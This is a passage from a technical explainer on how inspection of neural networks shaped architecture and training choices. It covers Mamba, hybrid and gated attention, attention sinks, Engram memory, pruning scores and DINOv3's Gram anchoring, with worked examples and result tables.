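where $x_t$ is now the input, $h_t$ is the state, Linear is a learned weighted sum, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the state is 5. A filler token with a gate $g_t$ close to 0 leaves it at 5. An input of 8 with a gate close to 1 replaces it with 8, and a gate of 0.5 gives 6.5.

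Gu and Dao tested selective updates within three architectures. Accuracy on selective copying was:

| Surrounding architecture | Fixed updates | Selective updates |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

The surrounding design made little difference once the updates were selective. On the induction heads task, a two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens was still perfectly accurate on sequences of more than a million. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice its training length, although Gu and Dao could test the attention models only up to 16,384 tokens because of memory limits.

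The advantage carried over to real text. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of standard language tests. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset, averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion parameters.

However, induction heads were only one of several influences on the design. Gu and Dao show that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of their selective updates, and they chose the formula for the step size because of that connection. They call selection "quite natural" and mention earlier models that let the step size vary. The main obstacle had been speed, because selective updates prevent a model from using the convolution that lets models with fixed updates process a whole text at once. Gu and Dao's solution was unrelated to induction heads: an algorithm that makes efficient use of a graphics card's fast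 memory.

Induction heads influenced Mamba, but less directly than Orgad and colleagues say. The discovery of these heads supplied one of two tasks that Mamba's new layer had to solve. The layer itself resembles a recurrent network's gate much more than a pair of attention heads.

### What hybrid models kept

Many later language models followed the H3 hybrid in keeping some attention layers. These layers use ordinary softmax attention, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The other layers use Mamba or linear attention, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

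| Model | Softmax attention layers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| H3 hybrid, 125 million parameters | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1 billion | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 1 in 8 | 12.5% |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | 1 in 5 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 8 of 32 | 25% |

Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear are also hybrids. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes the gains that motivate such models as primarily computational. Designers keep some softmax layers because the compressed state is worse at retrieving exact details. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), the report on the two Ring models, gives this reason, but the models' designers chose the proportion of softmax layers by trial and error. They trained models with different proportions, plotted how the loss fell with more computation, and balanced quality against efficiency.

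*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage mechanism in both transformers and state-space models. One head summarises each segment of the text in a single token, and a later head retrieves the relevant summary.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how hybrids look up a value in a list of eight key-value pairs. When they cut the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 short after each layer in turn, retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer. They then replaced the output of the three linear layers just before it, at the final token, with the output from a prompt about a different key. The model gave the other prompt's answer in 99% of cases. This showed that the linear layers determined which key to look up and the softmax layer retrieved its value.

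In all the models Zeng and colleagues studied, removing just the first linear layer cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with every softmax layer intact. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the linear layers contribute little beyond saving compute. These hybrids were already in use when they were analysed, so the findings can only guide the design of later ones.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

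An attention sink is a token, often the first in a text, that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. It is useful because softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

Suppose an induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and there isn't one. It can attend to four tokens, whose values are single numbers here for simplicity:

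| | First token | A | B | C | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | |
| Weights if all scores are 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Weights if the first token scores 5 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Weights if B also scores 8 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 | 4.76 |

When no token matches, an attention head that scores all tokens equally adds an average of irrelevant values to the current token. If the first token instead has a high score and a value near zero, it absorbs the attention and the head adds almost nothing. When another token does match, its score is higher than the first token's, so it gets the attention instead.

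A designer can build this function into the model instead of leaving the first token to provide it. One way is a learned sink, an extra number $b$ in the softmax that takes up weight but has no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) includes a proof that this is the same as multiplying ordinary attention by a gate. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\alpha_t$ its ordinary softmax weight, the new weight is

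$$\tilde\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\alpha_t\;\sigma\!\Big(\log\sum_j e^{s_j}-b\Big)$$

If we use only tokens A, B and C, each with a score of 0, and set $b=5$, their ordinary weights are one third each, which gives an average value of 4. The gate is 3/(3 + 148.4), or about 0.02, so the output is about 0.08, the same as when the first token acts as a sink.

### Gated attention: the search came first

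The other way is to add a gate directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, members of Alibaba's Qwen team and academic researchers, compared more than 30 variants. Their gate multiplies a vector $Y$ inside the attention layer by numbers between 0 and 1, which it computes from the layer's input $X$ with a learned matrix $W_\theta$:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

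The variants differed in where the gate was placed, whether it had one number per head or one per vector entry, and whether the heads shared it. Some added the gate's output instead of multiplying by it. The main comparison used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. This type of model has many small networks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

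| Change | Extra parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5% |
| 4 more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8% |
| Gate on queries | 201 million | 5.981 | 58.7% |
| Gate on keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.2% |
| Gate on values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Gate on head outputs, one number per entry | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8% |
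| Gate on head outputs, one number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Gate after the layer's final matrix | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.4% |

Gating the head outputs worked best. The version with one gate value per head achieved almost 90% of the best improvement in perplexity with only 1.6 million extra parameters, so the gain doesn't come from model size.

Qiu and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models without experts, and narrowed other layers to keep the number of parameters equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gain was smaller, with perplexity falling from 6.180 to 6.130 and MMLU rising from 59.1% to 59.6%. But the gate made training more stable. In a deeper model trained on 1 trillion tokens, training failed at a high learning rate (the size of each weight update) without the gate. With the gate, the same rate gave a perplexity of 7.078, compared with 7.363 for the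 ungated model at a lower rate.

The researchers then investigated why the gate helped and gave two reasons. The first is that it adds non-linearity. A head multiplies the tokens' vectors by one matrix to get values, and the layer later multiplies the head's output by another. With nothing non-linear between them, the two matrices act as a single, restricted matrix. A gate on the values or the head outputs adds non-linearity between them. The last variant in the table puts the gate after the second matrix, which explains why it had almost no effect. Normalising each head's output is a standard operation that also adds non-linearity, with almost no extra parameters. It lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving about two thirds of the best gate's improvement.

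The other reason is sparsity, meaning that most of the gate's values are close to zero. They averaged 0.116 in the best variant, so the gate usually blocks most of a head's output. When the researchers restricted these values to between 0.5 and 1, perplexity rose from 5.761 to 5.900.

Sparse gates also removed the attention sink. The first token's average share of attention across layers fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the best gate, but only to 45.1% with the restricted one. This fits the worked example, since a head that can close its gate no longer needs a token to absorb its attention.

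Removing the sink made little difference on texts of the length used in training. On RULER, a long-context test, models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens scored 79.8% at that length with the gate and 79.5% without it. The researchers then extended both models to handle 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the model with the gate scored 58.8% and the one without it scored 31.7%. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the extension, but have no rigorous explanation.

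The paper's account suggests that Qiu and colleagues worked by trial and error. They began the study because gates were common but nobody had isolated their effect. They had also found that another architecture, which used gates to choose between experts, kept much of its gain with only one expert. This result came from an ablation and did not involve attention maps. They then tried gates in five positions, three of which brought little benefit. If they had started from the sink diagnosis, they would have had less reason to test gates on queries and keys.

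Someone could have reached the same design from the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had already used gates to reduce extreme attention and outlying activations in smaller models. Its subtitle describes the method as "helping attention heads do nothing". Their 2025 study showed that a gate also improves large language models, which was not obvious from the attention maps.

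Both designs appear in released models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) gates its attention outputs, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) have a learned sink in every head. The learned sink is more closely linked to inspection, because its form copies what researchers had seen the first token doing.

### Engram and the work of early layers

Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University designed Engram, a memory for common phrases. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers waste their early layers working out familiar names. They cite an earlier analysis in which other researchers translated a model's internal state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. The state represented a country in the first three layers, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6. A lookup table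 could supply such information in one step.

For each token, the module works as follows:

1. Merge equivalent tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple", under one number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. Take the last two and the last three tokens. At the end of "Princess of Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. Turn each phrase into row numbers with several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that assign phrases to rows. Fetch those rows from large learned tables and join them into one vector $e$. Two phrases may share a row under one hash function, but they are unlikely to do so under all of them.
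4. Compute a key $k$ and a value $v$ from $e$, and compare the key with the token's current vector $h$ to set a gate $\alpha$.
5. Multiply the value by the gate, mix in values from a few earlier positions, and add the result to the token's vector.

The gate is

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, and RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. In a toy case with $d=4$ and no further learned scaling, vectors pointing the same way give $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, while opposite ones give 0.12. The model can thus suppress a phrase that doesn't fit the context.

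Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, of which 3.8 billion were active for any token. One was an ordinary mixture of experts with 72 selectable experts. The other had 55 and used the freed parameters for Engram.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| PopQA, facts | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9% | 55.9% |
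| HumanEval, programming | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Retrieving several items from a long text | 84.2% | 97.0% |

The designers settled the most important dimensions by trial and error. To choose the size of the Engram memory, they trained models that split the same number of inactive parameters between the memory and the experts in different proportions. Models that gave the memory 20% to 25% of these parameters performed best. In the larger of two sets of runs, this split reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109.

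The researchers tested where to place a memory of 1.6 billion parameters in a 12-layer model by adding it at one layer at a time, from the first to the last. Without the memory, the model had a loss of 1.808. Layer 2 was the best position, reducing the loss to 1.770. Layer 1 gave a higher loss, and results also worsened at greater depths. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 reduced the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

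Cheng and colleagues explain that by layer 2 attention has run once, which gives the gate some context, but the model has used little computation on assembling phrases. The earlier layer analysis supports early insertion, but it couldn't have shown that layer 2 would work better than layer 1. Speed also mattered, because the computer can fetch the required rows while the first layer is running. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card slowed text generation by at most 2.8%.

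The researchers used the logit lens and CKA on the trained 27-billion-parameter models to test whether Engram had freed the early layers. The logit lens showed that with Engram, intermediate predictions approached the final one sooner, especially in the early layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a table indexed by the last few tokens can directly supply a good guess at the next token, which could make predictions look more complete without any gain in reasoning.

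To compare layers with CKA, they found the five layers of the ordinary model most similar to each Engram layer and averaged their positions, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 with Engram corresponded to about layer 12 without it. They conclude that the memory effectively makes the network deeper. But they measured similarity only at the last token of named entities, where a phrase memory should help most, so the difference in depth may be smaller at other tokens. The benchmarks offer some independent support, since reasoning improved by 5 points and factual recall on PopQA by only 0.2.

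Switching off the memory in the trained model showed more clearly what the memory stores. The model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% on C3, a reading test that supplies the relevant text. Some of the drop may come from running the model in a state that did not occur in training.

The researchers also displayed the gate's values over sample sentences and saw it open at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great". This model has eight gate values for each token, and the researchers chose to show the ones that best matched such phrases.

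All these checks came after the design. Inspection may still have contributed, because the introduction gives earlier research on how layers assemble names as a reason for building the module. But it also cites the success of classical phrase-counting models, and other groups had already added phrase tables at the input of language models. That work could have led to Engram without any analysis of layers, and a sweep over depth would then have found layer 2.

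## Deciding what to prune

The designs described so far added something to a network, such as a layer, a few tokens or a memory. Pruning instead removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. A program usually uses internal measurements to choose which parts to remove, without anyone inspecting those parts, so inspection can help mainly by suggesting what to measure.

### The loop and its scores

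Most pruning methods repeat the same steps:

1. Give every part of the network a score. A part can be a single weight, a filter, an attention head or a whole layer.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring parts, along with any connections that now lead nowhere.
3. Fine-tune the network so that the remaining weights can adapt. Some methods skip this step.
4. Measure accuracy and size, and stop on reaching the target.

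Removing whole filters makes a network's weight arrays smaller, while removing single weights leaves the arrays the same shape with zeros scattered through them, which gives little speedup on ordinary hardware. Dead channels are easy to choose for pruning, but most channels do something, so the result depends on the score used to rank them.

The score that takes the least computation is weight magnitude, the square root of the sum of a filter's squared weights. It requires no data and is based on the assumption that small weights have small effects.

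Another option is to estimate how much the loss would change without the channel. Deleting each channel in turn and rerunning the network would take too long, so the usual method treats the loss $L$ as a straight line in the channel's output $f$:

$$L(f=0)\approx L(f)-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\Delta L|\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,f\right|$$

A single backward pass supplies the gradients for all channels. The estimate can be poor if the loss curves sharply between a channel's current output and zero.

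Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, took a score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that people use to highlight the pixels behind a classification. LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the correct class and passes it back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(a_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_k(a_kw_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

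Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. The relevance in each layer still adds up to 1. A filter's score is its total relevance, averaged over a set of reference images.

Inspection guided this score only loosely. Researchers developed LRP to produce pictures for people, and Yeom and colleagues reused the numbers behind the pictures.

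### Four channels, three orders

Suppose the score for the correct class is the sum of four channels' activations, each multiplied by one outgoing weight, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each point that the class score rises. With invented numbers, the pruning scores for one image are:

| Channel | Filter magnitude | Activation × outgoing weight | Estimated loss change | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
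| A | 2.0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.750 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 × −2.0 = −2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Pruning by magnitude would remove B first because its filter has small weights, and the class score would fall from 2 to −1. B's output matters most because the filter receives strong inputs. Pruning by the loss estimate would remove A instead, which would barely change the class score.

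Pruning by relevance would remove D because it counts against the correct class. The class score would rise to 4, but D may stop the network from assigning this class to other images. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that pruning worked best when they calculated both positive and negative relevance and first removed the channels closest to zero. In the example, this would remove A first and D third, the same order as with the loss estimate. The two methods can give different orders in deep networks, where gradients are often noisy.

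### Relevance scores with and without fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues adapted ImageNet classifiers to smaller datasets, then removed 5% of the filters at a time and fine-tuned after each step. Some of the resulting accuracies were:

| Network, dataset and filters removed | Unpruned | Magnitude | Loss estimate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 30% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
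| VGG-16, Scene 15, 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15, 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs, 60% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |

They describe the results with fine-tuning as very similar across scores. That is fair for VGG-16, but relevance led by 5 points with ResNet-50 on Scene 15, a set of photographs of places.

Pruning methods that remove the same number of filters can save different amounts of computation. In VGG-16 on Scene 15, the network pruned by relevance needed 6.94 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 4.66 billion for the one pruned by estimated loss. Pruning by relevance removed more filters from the later layers, where each filter applies at fewer positions. The resulting network was 1 point more accurate but needed about 50% more computation.

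The differences were much larger without fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues restricted each network to three random ImageNet classes and used ten images per class to calculate the scores. On ResNet-18, relevance beat the loss estimate by 62 points and beat magnitude by 48 at the pruning levels where the gaps were largest. The typical advantage was smaller.

Hatefi and colleagues added a comparison with random pruning, again using three classes and no fine-tuning. The table shows the largest share of parts they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 3 points:

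| Parts removed | Tuned relevance | 2019 relevance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 26% | 21% | 6% |
| ResNet-18 filters | 41% | 18% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 filters | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57% | 48% | 26% |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66% | 44% | 47% |

Relevance was far better than chance for pruning convolutional networks, but the 2019 version was no better than chance for attention heads. The researchers developed the tuned version by trial and error, searching for the combination of LRP propagation rules that best preserved accuracy as they pruned.

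A good explanation also did not guarantee good pruning. Pruning with LRP rules designed to explain this transformer's decisions faithfully could remove only 51% of its heads. The high pruning rates also depend on the narrow task. When the networks had to distinguish all 1,000 classes, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 could lose only a few percent of their parameters before accuracy fell noticeably, while the transformer could lose about 20% of its heads or neurons.

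*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to single weights in the language models Llama and OPT. The choice of reference texts determines what the pruned model keeps. With general text, the method finds weights that matter little for most purposes, while with examples of one task, it finds the weights that task needs. To reduce toxic output, the researchers compare relevance on toxic and ordinary text, then remove weights that matter mainly for the toxic examples. They report that the method can shrink models substantially with little loss of performance.

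### Pruning by hand with CNNPruner

*CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets a person decide which filters to prune. The tool plots each filter as a bubble whose position shows its sensitivity and whose size shows its instability. Sensitivity is the first-order loss estimate. Because this estimate varies with the order of the training images, the tool ranks the filters five times. Instability is the average distance of a filter's five ranks from their mean. For example, a filter ranked 10, 14, 9, 17 and 10 has a mean rank of 12 and an instability of (2 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 2)/5 = 2.8.

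High instability is usually a sign that a filter is unimportant, because filters with tiny sensitivities easily change places. The user drags a slider across the plot to choose how many filters to remove. After fine-tuning, the tool shows how far accuracy fell and how long it took to recover. It can also show what each filter responds to in a photograph, using a method related to the deconvnet.

Li and colleagues describe three cases. In the simplest, a network with 96 filters classified handwritten digits with 98.74% accuracy. The user looked at the plot and chose to remove a third of the filters at each step, and the program did everything else. After five steps, 14 filters remained, accuracy was still at least 98.50%, and computation had fallen by 97%.

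The second case compared manual and automated pruning. The network had 2,200 filters and distinguished cats from dogs with 92.76% accuracy. The goal was to shrink it while keeping accuracy above 92.5%. The user removed half of the filters, saw that accuracy fluctuated a lot during recovery, and removed only a quarter in the next step. Near the limit, the user used an estimator that draws a straight line between two pruned models to predict how many filters the target accuracy requires. The final network had 182 filters, 0.56% of the original parameters and an accuracy of 92.64%.

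The automated baseline removed half of the filters at every step and ended with a larger network. But halving 2,200 filters three times leaves 275, and a fourth halving leaves about 137, so this baseline could not have stopped near 182. When the researchers added the estimator to automated halving, it took 110 epochs of training, compared with 91 for the manual method. They acknowledge that removing 1% of the filters per step would give a better result than halving but require more computation. They didn't include such a run in the comparison.

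The comparison was unequal in effort because it counted training epochs but not the user's time. Two experts who tried the tool needed about 90 minutes for an introduction and practice. A program could also remove fewer filters at each step when recovery becomes difficult, without anyone looking at a plot, so the case supports adjusting that number more than it supports human judgement.

The third case relied more on pictures. A classifier of outdoor scenes had kept an overall accuracy of 85.16% after pruning, but its accuracy on buildings had dropped sharply. The user looked at what eight filters extracted from misclassified photographs of buildings. Filters 0 and 5, which the program had removed, gave clear outlines, while filters 1 and 6, which it had kept, gave mostly noise. Li and colleagues swapped the two pairs and repeated each version ten times:

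| Average over ten runs | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| Accuracy on all classes | 85.18% | 85.30% |

The repeated runs make this the best evidence for the tool, because a single lucky round of fine-tuning can't explain the gain. However, the revised plan mainly moved errors from one class to others. Based on counts of the images that pruning fixed or spoiled, it classified about 21 more buildings correctly but about 17 fewer images from the other classes, which is useful if buildings matter most.

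The user also chose the filters by studying test images, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same test set, so the gain may be smaller on new photographs. They did not try the obvious automated alternative of recalculating sensitivity using only images of buildings.

### Dropping whole layers from language models

Because token vectors keep the same size throughout a transformer, a designer can delete a layer and pass its input straight to the next one. A simple way to choose a layer is to compare the vector $h_l$ that enters it with the vector $h_{l+1}$ that leaves it, averaged over many tokens:

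$$\text{change}=1-\cos(h_l,h_{l+1})$$

Suppose a token's vector has a length of 10. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine is 10/√101, or 0.995, so the change is 0.005. If another layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles, the change is 0.106. The designer would drop the layer with the smaller change first. To remove several consecutive layers, the designer can use the same formula to compare the vector before the group with the vector after it.

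This score needs only a forward pass over sample text, but it measures how large a change is, not whether the change is useful. A later layer may depend on a small change, and a large one may be irrelevant to the tasks the designer cares about. The cosine also misses changes in a vector's length.

A single layer can also be vital to one task, as the first linear layer was to retrieval in the hybrid models. An average score can hide such a failure, so a designer who removes layers should test exact retrieval and other demanding tasks separately. Pruning may also change properties other than task performance. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines how pruning attention layers affects the faithfulness of a model's explanations and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

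Another approach measures the effect on the task directly. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* masks one attention head at a time while the model works on a small set of reasoning problems, and estimates how much performance falls. It then uses these estimates to choose which individual weights to remove, without further training. This avoids the assumption that a small change is unimportant, but the scores depend on the problems chosen.

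### Random pruning and replaceable channels

A score is only worth calculating if it works better than choosing parts at random. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, included random pruning in a comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed between 10% and 95% of the channels, fine-tuned each network for at most 200 batches of images, and plotted accuracy against the computation saved. The table gives the area under that curve, averaged over five trained copies of each network, so higher is better:

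| Score | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |
| Magnitude | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Loss estimate | 0.349 | 0.482 | 0.329 |
| Best task-relevance score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Best replaceability score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |

Random pruning easily beat both magnitude pruning and the loss estimate on ResNet-18, and only magnitude pruning beat it on VGG-16. It was the worst of the five methods on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones.

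Part of the explanation may be how each method distributes its cuts across layers. Random pruning removes about the same share of channels from every layer. Pruning by score with one threshold for the whole network can remove almost all of a layer whose scores happen to be on a smaller scale. In the 2019 experiments, pruning by magnitude or gradient-based scores sometimes disconnected the input from the output unless the researchers first normalised the scores within each layer. A score that ranks the channels within a layer well may therefore still do worse than random pruning.

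Safaai and colleagues propose another reason why informed scores can fail: a channel can be highly relevant to the task and still be easy to replace. They measure relevance by the correlation $\rho$ between a channel's average activation and the margin by which the correct class beats the best wrong one. They convert it to an amount of information:

$$I=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.05. The researchers use the same formula to measure how much two channels in a layer overlap.

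Suppose two channels each have a correlation of 0.9 with the margin but are near copies, while a third has a correlation of only 0.3 and resembles no other channel. Pruning by relevance score would remove the third. But removing one of the copies would do little harm if the next layer learned to give the other more weight, whereas nothing in the layer could replace the third channel.

In early layers, 28% to 48% of channels had a single near-duplicate. In the deepest layers, most channels could be reconstructed only from ten or more others. A designer could therefore reasonably target duplicate pairs for pruning near the input, but would have to consider groups of channels in deeper layers.

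To test whether other channels could compensate for a missing one, the researchers removed 2,720 channels one at a time and replaced each with a weighted sum of eight others from the same layer. When removing a channel noticeably increased the loss, this substitution helped in 84% of cases and typically reversed about two thirds of the increase. Recovery tended to be greater when the eight channels could reconstruct the missing one more accurately, even among channels of similar task relevance. This is partly true by construction, since the reconstruction replaced the channel.

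In a more independent test, the researchers tried to predict the damage caused by removal alone. They first ranked channels by how strongly they respond to variation in their input, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.125 with low damage. Adding information about overlap raised the correlation to 0.171. Replaceability therefore helps predict which channels are safe to remove, but most of the variation in damage remains unexplained.

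In the pruning tests, the best replaceability score beat the best task-relevance score on all three networks and in 11 further combinations of network and dataset. Some of this advantage may come from how the methods spread cuts across layers. In the main comparison on ResNet-18, pruning with a simple replaceability score reached 0.713, compared with 0.694 for a comparable task-relevance score. The best replaceability method reached 0.774, but it also used gradients to decide how much to remove from each layer. Safaai and colleagues did not test LRP, so their results don't show that it would do badly.

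Replaceability also helps to explain the earlier results, because a network with many interchangeable parts can be pruned well in many ways. Yeom and colleagues pruned small test networks by magnitude and by relevance, and often obtained similar accuracy although the two scores removed almost entirely different neurons. The first 250 of 3,000 neurons selected by each score overlapped by 0.2% to 9.8%, compared with about 8% for two random selections.

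It could also explain why informed scores had their largest advantage without fine-tuning. If a network loses one of two identical channels and cannot adjust its weights, the signal to the next layer is half as strong. A score then has to identify parts that the network can lose without any adjustment. With fine-tuning, the remaining channel can compensate, so the initial choice matters less.

The amount of fine-tuning needed for this is uncertain, and a little more of it doesn't always narrow the gap. Safaai and colleagues removed half of the channels from a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, then varied the number of training batches:

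| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 50 batches | 200 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| Loss estimate | 7.5% | 20.4% |
| Replaceability, gradual version | 21.5% | 45.9% |
| Replaceability, basic version | 4.1% | 10.9% |

The gradual version's lead over magnitude pruning grew from 13 to 23 points, while the basic version stayed behind magnitude pruning. Even 200 batches is a short recovery period, and all four networks were probably still improving. The ranking may change with more training, so a designer who can train for longer should compare the scores at that length and include random pruning.

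## Changing the training after inspecting features

Inspecting features can also lead people to change how they train a network, but not its layers. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2013 when they rescaled the filters that dominated their first layer. Later researchers have changed training to get better features and to stop networks from relying on cues that fail outside the training data.

### Patch similarities that deteriorated during training

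*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's successor to DINOv2. The new model is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on well over a billion unlabelled images. Training used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights were a running average of the student's. For the DINO loss, the copies received different crops of an image, and the student had to match the teacher's summary of the whole image. For the iBOT loss, the student received an image with some patches hidden and had to predict the teacher's output for those patches.

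The researchers used linear probes to track progress. ImageNet accuracy, measured from the class token, rose throughout training. Segmentation performance, measured from the patch vectors, peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. A version with 1.1 billion parameters also got worse at segmentation.

To find out why, they chose one patch in a photograph and mapped its cosine similarity to every other patch. After 200,000 steps the map was smooth, and only patches in the relevant area were similar to the chosen one. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to it. The patch vectors had also gradually become more like the class token, which suggests that they held less information about their own part of the image. High-norm tokens were not responsible, because the model had four registers and the norms of its patch vectors stayed stable.

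### How Gram anchoring works

Each of these similarity maps is one row of the Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between every pair of patch vectors. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If both vectors have length 1, it equals their cosine similarity.

Suppose an image has three patches, two showing a dog and one showing grass, and each patch has a vector of two numbers. Early in training the vectors are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). Later the grass vector drifts to (0.6, 0.8) and the others stay the same. The Gram matrix changes like this:

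| | Dog, patch 1 | Dog, patch 2 | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog, patch 1** | 1 | 0.96 | 0 → 0.60 |
| **Dog, patch 2** | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 → 0.80 |
| **Grass** | 0 → 0.60 | 0.28 → 0.80 | 1 |

The grass has become similar to the dog, which would make it harder to separate the two. Siméoni and colleagues penalise such changes with a loss they call Gram anchoring:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\mathsf T}-X_GX_G^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$$

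$X_S$ contains the student's patch vectors, one per row and each scaled to length 1. $X_G$ contains those of the Gram teacher, an earlier version of the network. In the example, two similarities changed, by 0.6 and 0.52, and each appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × (0.6² + 0.52²), or about 1.26.

The loss depends only on the similarities between patches. If all three early vectors turned by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−1, 0), every dot product would stay the same and the loss would be zero. The network can therefore keep changing its features to improve recognition, as long as it preserves these similarities.

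The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train with the ordinary losses for a million steps.
2. Load the teacher saved at step 200,000, when the similarity maps were still clean, as the Gram teacher.
3. Give the Gram teacher each image at twice the normal resolution, then shrink its grid of patch vectors to the student's size. This smooths out irregular patches.
4. Continue training with the Gram loss added to the others.
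5. Every 10,000 steps, replace the Gram teacher with the current teacher.

The late start saves computation, and the loss could still repair badly degraded features. Segmentation improved substantially within the first 10,000 steps. The researchers tested several Gram teachers, with segmentation scores from ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes:

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
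|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

The segmentation score rose by 5.4 points, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2 points. As expected from the diagnosis, a Gram teacher taken from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, because its own similarities had already deteriorated.

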